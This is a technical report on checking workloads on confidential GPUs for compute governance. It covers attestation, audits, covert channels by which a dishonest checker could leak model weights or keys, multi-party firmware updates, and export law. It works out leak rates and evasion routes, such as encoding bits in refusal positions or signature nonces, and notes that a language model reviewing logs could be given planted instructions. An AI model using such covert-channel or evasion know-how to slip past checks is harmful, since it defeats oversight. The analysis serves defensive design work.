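With a locked image, every edit to the training code changes the measurement. If the measured image contained the framework and the customer's scripts could reach the GPU only through it, a research team could edit its scripts several times a day without changing the measurement. The framework would limit what those scripts could do, and Petrie and Aarne note that developers would have to adapt their work to those limits. They also warn that existing tools such as PyTorch may contain vulnerabilities because they were not written to be secure.

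#### Repeating a sample

An auditor can also test declarations by having some of the work repeated. Gloria Z describes a scheme in which a data centre logs which model produced which output from which input, using hashes in place of the raw data. All traffic passes encrypted through a gateway, and the auditor picks packets at random. The data centre must then show that each chosen packet matches its earlier log and reproduce the result inside a confidential virtual machine.

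The chance of catching a false log depends on the number of samples. If a fraction f of the entries is false and the auditor checks n of them,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of entries are false, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. The checks finish too late to decide whether to admit the job that produced the entries, but a gate could make the next licence depend on the outcome. The method also requires results that a second machine can reproduce, and Petrie and Aarne warn that hidden state inside an accelerator could make this difficult.

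#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would not need a chip maker's signature, so it would appeal to rival states. The customer would publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then prove that a given output came from that model. The inspector could check the proof on its own computers.

The obstacle is still the slowdown of several orders of magnitude mentioned earlier. Suppose it were a factor of 1,000 and applied to training as well as inference. A job that took 1,000 GPUs 30 days would then need

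1,000 × 30 days = 30,000 days, or about 82 years

on the same GPUs, or a million GPUs for a month if the work divided perfectly. Proofs are more practical for small statements. Gloria Z mentions proving a user's age to an access-control system without identifying the user. A proof that a job's hash appears on an approved list, without revealing which entry it is, would be of a similar kind. Even a proof of a whole computation would leave open what else the customer's GPUs had been doing.

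| Method | What it can establish on a confidential GPU | What the inspector has to trust | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of a locked image | Which software the machine loaded | The CPU's isolation and signature | Says little about later inputs |
| Declared compute graph | Which operations the job should perform | Measured software that compares the declaration with the job | Routes that depend on data |
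| Restricted framework | That the job used only permitted functions | The framework's code and the CPU's isolation | Developers have to adapt their work |
| Repeating a sample | That sampled outputs came from the declared model and inputs | The machine that repeats the work | Comes after the fact |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That an output came from a committed model | The proof system | Far too slow for large jobs |

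### What a matching hash leaves open

The main weakness of admission by attestation is that a hash identifies only the program a machine loaded. The program's behavior also depends on its inputs, and sometimes on code that did not exist when the machine took the measurement.

An approved image that contains a Python interpreter is a simple example, because the interpreter runs whichever script it receives. If the checker does not examine scripts, a customer could send a permitted script on Monday and a forbidden one on Tuesday, and the launch measurement would be the same on both days. The same problem arises with software that writes and compiles its own GPU kernels while it runs, and with an AI agent that writes and executes programs.

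ANSSI describes the gap at the hardware level. A confidential virtual machine can add memory after it starts, and the attestation report does not cover the contents of that memory. The usual remedy is a chain, starting from the measured code, in which each piece of code checks the next before running it. Today the chain usually stops once the operating system has started, before the customer's program runs.

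An inspector can extend the chain by requiring the checker to approve every script and kernel before it runs, including those that the job generates. The checker could instead approve the program that generates the code, but only if its checks covered everything that program could produce. This is feasible for a compiler that turns a fixed model into kernels, but not for an agent that can write any program.

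Input data is harder to approve because nobody can list every permitted input in advance. A hash of the weights can show that a company is running an approved model, but not what prompts the model will receive. An approved inference program could also generate training examples for a forbidden model elsewhere, and the job would still pass the gate because its measurements would be ordinary throughout.

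### How far the signatures can be believed

Every report depends on a signing key that should never leave the chip. ANSSI notes that such keys have leaked through attacks on the hardware and through weak cryptography. The two hardware studies it cites, from 2021 and 2025, describe attacks that defeated protections in AMD's processors. Its example of weak cryptography is a flaw in how AMD's processors verified updates to their internal code, which Google's security team reported in 2024. Intel's older technology, SGX, also has a long record of reported vulnerabilities.

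The vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so a vendor can treat a successful one as outside the product's purpose. Gu and colleagues consider opening a GPU's package and probing the chip difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This gives some reason to trust the GPU's report, but most of the evidence about the job comes from the CPU.

The two government documents treat the subject very differently:

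| Question | NIST draft, May 2026 | ANSSI, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical attack | Not discussed | Outside the vendors' targets, and able to void everything attestation guarantees |
| Hostile administrator | Much harder to succeed if the platform is patched and attested | Too strong for the technology if the attack is targeted and active |
| Attestation in the cloud | Gives a worked example on Azure | Cannot cover the whole software chain on current cloud virtual machines |
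| Independent certification | Not discussed | No platform has been through a Common Criteria evaluation, the international scheme for certifying security products |

The two sources differ partly because they have different purposes. Bartock and colleagues, one of whom works for Intel, show organisations how to set up a key release, and limit their claims with phrases such as "under normal operation". ANSSI advises users on whether to trust the result. An inspector is in the position ANSSI has in mind, because it has to consider that a customer may be trying to cheat.

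The damage from a stolen key depends partly on how the gate uses the reports. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, if the gate accepts a report from any genuine CPU, a developer that extracts the key from one CPU can sign false reports for the whole cluster. If the gate instead keeps a register of which CPUs belong in which server, the developer has to extract a key for each of the 1,250 servers. The register helps less against a flaw that software alone can exploit, because the developer could repeat that attack on every server with little effort.

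Key design also matters. Vaswani and colleagues have the IPU's security chip generate its own secret at the end of manufacturing, so that even the manufacturer never holds a copy. They assume an attacker may control the factory and later have physical access to the server, a stricter assumption than the CPU vendors make. Their prototype did not protect against such an attacker, because the security chip was separate from the IPU and someone with access to the board could attack the connection between them. They expected a later version to put both on one chip.

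#### Clusters that the customer owns

This kind of evidence is hardest to rely on when the customer also operates the cluster, because the customer is then a suspect with physical access to the servers. Gloria Z observes that cameras and locked cages deter a rogue employee at an ordinary data centre. A developer that owns the building, however, controls the cameras and holds the keys to the cages.

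Owning the servers also removes a limit that ANSSI found in the cloud, where the provider supplies some of the startup software and customers cannot review or replace it. On servers without a cloud provider's software, experts can build an attestation chain that covers everything from the firmware to the customer's program. Attestation can therefore be most complete on machines whose owner has the best opportunity to defeat it physically.

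The owner also decides when to install firmware updates, so it can run a vulnerable version until the gate's grace period ends. It can buy identical servers that the inspector never sees and practise attacks on them, where destroying a chip costs only money. To stop the owner from then using those attacks, the inspector would need to seal the registered servers and check the seals on unannounced visits, in addition to relying on the signed reports.

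## Limiting what the inspector learns and checking that it obeys

A checker has to read a job to judge its contents, but it endangers the customer's secrets only if it can pass them on. That holds whether it runs in the customer's virtual machine, on a relay or in the GPU's firmware. The most it can reveal depends on how many different outputs it can produce and how often:

leaked bits per second ≤ log2(number of distinguishable outputs) × outputs per second

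A verdict of "admit" or "refuse" has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. A one-kilobyte log record can carry 8,000.

### How fast a dishonest checker could leak a model

Consider a language model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers:

70 × 10^9 × 8 = 5.6 × 10^11 bits, or 70 GB

Petrie and Aarne estimated ten kernels a second per GPU and a one-kilobyte record for each, which comes to 80,000 bits a second. An honest record describes a kernel and contains no weights. A dishonest checker could hide pieces of the weights in the same records, and the inspector would have the whole model after

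5.6 × 10^11 ÷ 80,000 = 7 × 10^6 seconds, or about 81 days

If 1,000 GPUs each sent a different piece, it would take about two hours.

| Output | Bits per second, one GPU | Whole model, one GPU | Whole model, 1,000 GPUs | One 256-bit key, one GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full record of every kernel | 80,000 | 81 days | 2 hours | Fits in a single record |
| One-bit verdict on every kernel | 10 | 1,800 years | 1.8 years | 26 seconds |
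| One-bit verdict on one job a day | About 0.00001 | 1.5 billion years | 1.5 million years, with a separate job on each | 256 days |

One-bit verdicts make it impractical to leak the weights directly, but an inspector that gives a verdict on every kernel could still leak a session key in less than half a minute. That may be enough to steal the model, because the operator can record the customer's encrypted weights as they pass through the staging buffer, and anyone with the recording and the right key can decrypt them. This attack requires the inspector and the operator to cooperate or to be the same organisation, as when a cloud provider runs the check for a regulator. Changing the keys often would help only if each new key were independent of the last, because otherwise the inspector could leak the secret from which the driver derives them all.

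A customer would notice if a checker leaked a key by refusing half of the permitted kernels, but the checker could leak it with far fewer refusals. If it refuses one kernel in each block of 1,024, the position of the refused kernel encodes log2(1,024) = 10 bits. It could then leak a 256-bit key with 26 refusals over 26,624 kernels, which would take about 44 minutes, and the customer might blame the refusals on a bug.

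#### Hidden room in a one-bit answer

Timing can carry information too. If the gate can tell apart 1,024 different delays before a verdict arrives, each verdict carries ten extra bits.

Signatures can also leak information, though less obviously. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor can issue a signed certificate that the job met the rule, and the chip's owner decides whether to show it to anyone. The certificate's text is fixed, but many signature schemes, including the widely used ECDSA, need a fresh secret number for every signature, and someone who knows the signing key can work out that number afterwards. A dishonest device could use the customer's 256-bit session key as the secret number, and anyone with a copy of the device's signing key could then recover the session key from one certificate. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described hidden channels of this kind in 1983.

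One remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, as some forms of RSA do. But Petrie and Aarne prefer signatures that resist quantum computers, and the standard quantum-resistant schemes allow many valid signatures for each message. It may be simpler to have a separate component sign the verdict without receiving the job.

The flexHEG table for counting a cluster's operations has a similar flaw. Every accelerator has a random 16-byte identifier, so the table for a million accelerators contains 16 MB of random data, which looks just like encrypted weights. About 4,400 such tables could hold the 70 GB model. Petrie and Aarne want certificates to include the table so that someone can later combine several results without counting operations twice. A customer would be safer if the interlocks kept the table private and reported only whether the total was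 under the limit.

#### Design rules

These calculations suggest some rules for anyone designing a check:

- Issue one verdict per job or licence period. Decisions about single kernels should stay inside the protected component.
- Send every verdict in the same format and at a fixed time. A code that gives one of 16 reasons for a refusal adds four bits, so only the customer should receive it.
- Wipe the checker's memory between jobs, so that a verdict on one job cannot carry secrets from another.
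- Keep session keys away from the checker where possible. This is possible inside a virtual machine but not on a relay.
- Pass outgoing certificates through the customer, who can check their format but cannot forge them. Licences can come in through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, as Petrie and Aarne suggest.
- Limit the speed of the outgoing connection in hardware. Gloria Z points out that a cable's bandwidth caps theft even when the security software fails. At 100 bits a second, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 177 years to leave.

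These rules limit how much leaks, but a dishonest checker could still use its one-bit verdict on each job to report whether the training data mentions a certain company or weapon. To rule that out, the customer needs to know what the checker does with the job.

### Checking that the checker is the published one

Publishing the checker's source code lets the customer see what it tests and what it sends out. The customer can confirm that the published code is the code that runs by applying the inspector's own method to the checker. The customer rebuilds the checker from source and sends a job only after its attestation report shows the same hash.

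Gloria Z warns against putting sensitive data into a protected machine before verifying it, because there is then a period in which nobody outside has confirmed that the machine is sound. A build stays reproducible only if its instructions specify every compiler and library by hash.

The inspector could still publish one version for everybody and sign a second for a single customer it wanted to spy on. Private AI services face the same suspicion, and Gloria Z recommends a public log of releases. In its simplest form, each entry fixes all the earlier ones:

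new log value = hash(previous log value, new entry)

Nobody can delete or edit an old log entry without changing every later value, including those that customers have already saved. Customers should also compare their latest values with one another, since the inspector could otherwise show each a different log. If the device refuses any program that is not in the log, the inspector cannot use a special version of its program without leaving a public record.

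#### Flaws that survive publication

Reviewers can read every line of a program and still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two cryptographic standards, DES and the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that mutually suspicious states design the device together and justify each choice to the others. This joint process matters most for physical defences, because reviewers have better methods for checking code and chip logic.

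The chip could also differ from its published design. Petrie and Aarne propose scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the design, or running the check on a programmable chip, whose regular structure may be easier to inspect. Gloria Z notes that some open designs for security chips are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Fabrication is still hard for outsiders to follow.

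Rival blocs could avoid much of this if each built its own processor to the same specification. Every input would go to both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. This would also limit leaks, because if one processor altered its verdict to signal a secret, the two verdicts would not match. Aarne and Petrie give an illustrative overhead of 10% instead of 5%. The blocs would still need a mutually trusted enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, perhaps one enclosure inside another.

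However, if disagreement between the processors triggers a lockdown, each bloc can stop the other's chips by having its own processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne describe an alternative that uses three processors from different manufacturers and a two-thirds vote, so a single dishonest processor cannot stop the chips.

### Who can change the rule

A fixed check would soon be out of date, but whoever can update the checker can replace an honest one. The 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, proposed that several parties jointly sign each new version. Petrie and Aarne spell out the test that the device would run:

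1. It computes a hash of the new firmware.
2. It goes through the attached signatures and ignores any from an unknown signer or from one it has already counted.
3. It checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key.
4. It installs the firmware if at least k of the n authorised parties have signed.

With five parties and k = 4, any four can impose an update and any two can block one. In general, any n − k + 1 of the n parties can block an update. A higher k protects customers from a hostile rule, but it also makes security flaws harder to fix. A fix would need the same four signatures, so two parties that benefited from a flaw could block the fix.

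Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. The customer's signature could also be required for any change that adds to what the checker may send out. The customer should not be able to veto changes to the rule the checker enforces, because it could then block changes that would prohibit what it is doing.

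A signature proves that a party approved an update, but it is much harder to prove that the party never signed a different one. That would probably require hardware evidence from every device that holds the party's private key. The public log mostly solves this problem, because a device that accepts only logged versions would reject a secret update.

Customers might also decline an unwelcome update. To prevent this, each operating licence can state the oldest version allowed. With three-month licences, a customer could keep running the old rule for up to three months. The parties could also promise never to go below a baseline, for example a right to run at reduced speed that no update can revoke. But if the baseline version turned out to have a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the users' help.

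### Published rules and secret classifiers

Some rules work just as well when they are public. A customer who knows the list of approved hashes still cannot produce a forbidden program with an approved hash, and publishing a limit on model size does not make it easier to exceed. Publishing these rules also lets customers test their jobs before submitting them.

Classifiers are different because they look for typical patterns. Petrie and Aarne warn that an adversary could keep modifying a forbidden job until the classifier accepts it, much as Rahman and Tajdari's attackers did with their copy of the power classifier. Cheating is much riskier for a customer that cannot see the classifier. The inspector can increase the risk further by running each new classifier on old logs, since a disguise that fools the current classifier may not fool a later one. This requires keeping the logs, which the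 customer could hold in encrypted form.

Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep a classifier secret from a state, and some agreements depend on openness. A customer also cannot tell what a secret classifier looks for, which might be the training of a forbidden model or work for a particular client.

As a compromise, the inspector could publish the program that runs the classifier and the format of its output, and keep only the classifier's parameters secret. It would put a hash of the parameters in the public log, have the other signatories examine them, and publish them when the classifier is retired. Customers would know from the start the most that the classifier could send out, and once the parameters were published, they could check whether the inspector had used it to look for anything improper.

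Petrie and Aarne also consider having a language model review the kernel logs on the customer's premises, which would reassure the customer that nothing leaves the site. But a customer could put instructions to the model in the material it reviews, and neither side could predict the model's answers as well as the results of checking against a list.

### False refusals and appeals

The number of wrong refusals depends on how often the checker decides. On 1,000 GPUs, a check of every kernel would make

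1,000 × 10 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^8 decisions a day

At an error rate of one in a million, the check would refuse 864 permitted kernels every day. A classifier would have to be far better than any described earlier to reach that rate. Comparing hashes almost never goes wrong by chance, but the list of permitted hashes can go out of date. After a driver update, the compiler may turn the same program into different machine code, and the check would refuse every job until the inspector updated the list.

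If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a refusal that leaves 1,000 of them idle for a day costs $48,000. The customer may also be unable to contest the refusal without disclosing the job that confidential mode protects.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the customer appeal with a minimal example, a different job that is plainly allowed and that the checker also refuses. An appeal might go like this:

1. The checker tells the customer, and nobody else, which test the job failed.
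2. The customer strips the job down while it still fails. It could replace the weights with random numbers and the data with public text, then remove layers one at a time.
3. The customer sends the small job to a reviewer, who runs it on the same version of the checker.
4. If the reviewer agrees that the small job is allowed, the signatories correct the rule or the list, and the log records the change.
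5. The customer resubmits the original job, which nobody outside has seen.

The small job still reveals the feature that caused the refusal, which may be a new technique. If the customer would rather not disclose it, a second, more thorough checker could examine the full job inside a protected machine and return only a verdict. A successful appeal shows only that the test was faulty, so the original job must still pass the corrected test.

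A secret classifier makes the second step difficult, because customers cannot run it themselves. The inspector could offer a service that tests small jobs, but a cheating customer could use it to refine a disguise for their workload. Limiting the number of queries would slow down both cheating and honest appeals.

While the appeal is pending, the job could run on a short licence. A one-day licence on 1,000 H100s allows at most 1.7 × 10^23 operations, less than 2% of a 10^25 limit. For rules about size, allowing that much seems reasonable because it avoids most of the damage from a wrong refusal. It would not be reasonable for a rule against a job that could do harm within hours.

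An appeal can help only if the refusal can be reversed. The flexHEG response to tampering may be irreversible, since the 2024 memo mentioned nanothermite, an incendiary material, as one way to disable a chip. With that method, a false alarm would destroy the chip before anyone could object.

### What interception did to encrypted web traffic

No one appears to have operated a relay on a confidential GPU, but companies have run similar interceptors on the web for years. Antivirus programs and corporate security appliances intercept encrypted connections (HTTPS) to look for malware or stolen documents. The interceptor accepts the browser's connection in place of the website, reads the traffic and opens a second connection to the website. It needs its own root certificate on the user's computer, much as a relay would need the customer's driver to accept a new certificate.

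Durumeric, Ma, Springall and colleagues (2017) measured the results in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*. They examined nearly eight billion connections at three places, comparing the browser named in each connection with how the connection set up encryption. Every browser does this in a characteristic way, so a mismatch suggested that something in between had opened the connection.

| Where they measured | Share of connections intercepted | Share of intercepted connections that became less secure |
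| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox's update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, a network that delivers many websites | 10.9% (US traffic) | 54% |

Between 10% and 40% of the intercepted connections offered encryption methods that attackers could already break. The interceptor improved security for some old browsers, but Durumeric and colleagues considered these gains modest compared with the damage. Users could not see any of this, because a browser shows the quality of its own connection to the interceptor, not of the interceptor's connection to the website.

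A GPU customer should expect similar mistakes from a relay's maker. The customer also has the same blind spot, because it has to trust that the relay's second session ends at the right GPU. The relay's task is easier in other ways. Web interceptors had to work with many browsers and sites, some very old, and their makers often fell behind. A relay only has to handle one kind of device on each side and a short list of permitted encryption methods. It can also attest to its own firmware, which lets a customer refuse a version with known flaws.

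The comparison understates the risk of the relay, because few attackers cared about any particular office appliance, whereas a relay in front of a frontier model would hold the keys to one of the most valuable files in the world.

### Scanning on users' devices

The debate about scanning private messages and photographs is closer to the problem of a checker inside the virtual machine, because the scan runs on the user's side before encryption. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The design had several of the safeguards discussed above. Apple could not read any matches until an account had about 30, and a person would then review them. A user who lost an account could appeal. The list would include only images reported by at least two child-protection organisations in different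 jurisdictions, and Apple would publish a hash of the list so users could confirm that everyone had the same one.

Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching function from Apple's software and produced different images that it treated as the same. Apple postponed the plan and abandoned it in December 2022.

In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2021) argue against scanning on users' devices because it examines everyone's private material without suspicion, and users cannot tell what is on the list of material it searches for. A government could demand new entries, and users' phones would then scan for them. They also expect criminals to evade the scan and attackers to abuse it.

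Levy and Robinson (2022), two technical directors at British intelligence agencies, disagreed in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. They found no reason why scanning on devices could not be safe in many situations, provided that designers deal with specific risks one by one. They argued that critics had treated the weaknesses of particular designs as weaknesses of the whole idea.

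Both arguments apply to a GPU checker, but with different force. A company training a model has lawyers, can read the source code and has agreed to a contract, and it has a weaker claim to privacy than a person sending family photographs. Apple's function had to recognise resized images, which made false matches possible, whereas a GPU checker can use exact hashes that nobody knows how to forge.

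The worry about expansion applies here almost unchanged. Hardware that enforces a limit on training size today can enforce a list of forbidden subjects after one update. An iPhone owner could buy another phone, but a developer that depends on NVIDIA's chips may have no alternative. Requiring several signatures for an update makes expansion slower and more visible, but cannot prevent it if all the signers agree to it.

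### The dispute over backdoors in the H20

Governments already argue about control features that may not exist. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, which the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors and supply documents, citing calls from US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and claims that tracking and remote shutdown were already feasible. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

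NVIDIA denied it, and a few days later published a post by its chief security officer titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* The post argues that any such switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. It accepts optional software, such as a tool for finding a lost phone, if the user knows about it and agrees to it. It also recalls the Clipper chip, a US government scheme of the 1990s for encrypted telephones that kept a copy of each key for the authorities. The chip alarmed customers, and in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat its access mechanism, partly because only a 16-bit checksum protected it.

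Neither government can settle the matter with an attestation report, because the report relies on NVIDIA's signature and China suspects NVIDIA. Open firmware and independent scans of the chips would be more convincing, but NVIDIA would have to disclose designs it regards as trade secrets.

#### From optional software to a condition of sale

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers could install to monitor their GPUs. Reuters reported at the time that it would use the GPUs' confidential-computing features, along with the delay in messages to NVIDIA's servers, to estimate where a chip was. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply sets a limit:

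distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A server can check roughly how far away the chip is by timing its reply, without learning anything about the job. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Slow networks can make the chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer, provided that only the genuine chip can sign the reply.

Eleven months later, NVIDIA moved to require the previously optional tool for some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool will verify the chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department, and NVIDIA says it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA also plans to inspect sites after delivery, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict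 guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties.

This supports a customer's suspicion that an optional feature can become compulsory. It does not show that the H20 had a backdoor, and a declared tool is very different from a hidden switch. Still, Chinese officials, and perhaps other foreign buyers, are likely to see Fleet Intelligence as a precedent for any proposed content check.

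### What the law requires

The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, concerns smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and periodic visits to the buyer's site would count. Rehman, who has no legal training, rightly objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner could move chips before a visit.

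The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment.

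The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed agreed to keep all three in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

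The 2024 flexHEG memo expressed the hope that private checks on the chip would make location tracking and human inspections unnecessary. Congress is instead moving toward location tracking. A chip's location is much easier to verify than what it is computing, and tracking it leaves confidential mode intact.

#### The remote-access rule

A rule already in force deals with computing as well as chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in November 2026 to stop companies from renting abroad what they may not import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or another listed country. The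 measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100,

1,980 × 8 = 15,840, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 GPUs

An operator can apply that threshold by counting GPUs while confidential mode is on. Identifying the customer is harder. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that exporters should keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If a data centre will not supply the information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule then presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

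Neither this rule nor the Chip Security Act requires anyone to inspect what a job contains, and no rule now in force elsewhere appears to do so. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the developer counts the operations and notifies the European Commission.

The remote-access rule does depend on what the customer is computing in two cases. Katten notes that it also covers customers who train models on behalf of a company from a listed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A cloud provider can ask a customer for contracts and a written description, but on a confidential GPU it cannot look at the job to check whether a supposed recommender is a language model. A customer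 that wants the exemption might therefore volunteer attested evidence of its software, and the provider would have a commercial reason to accept it.
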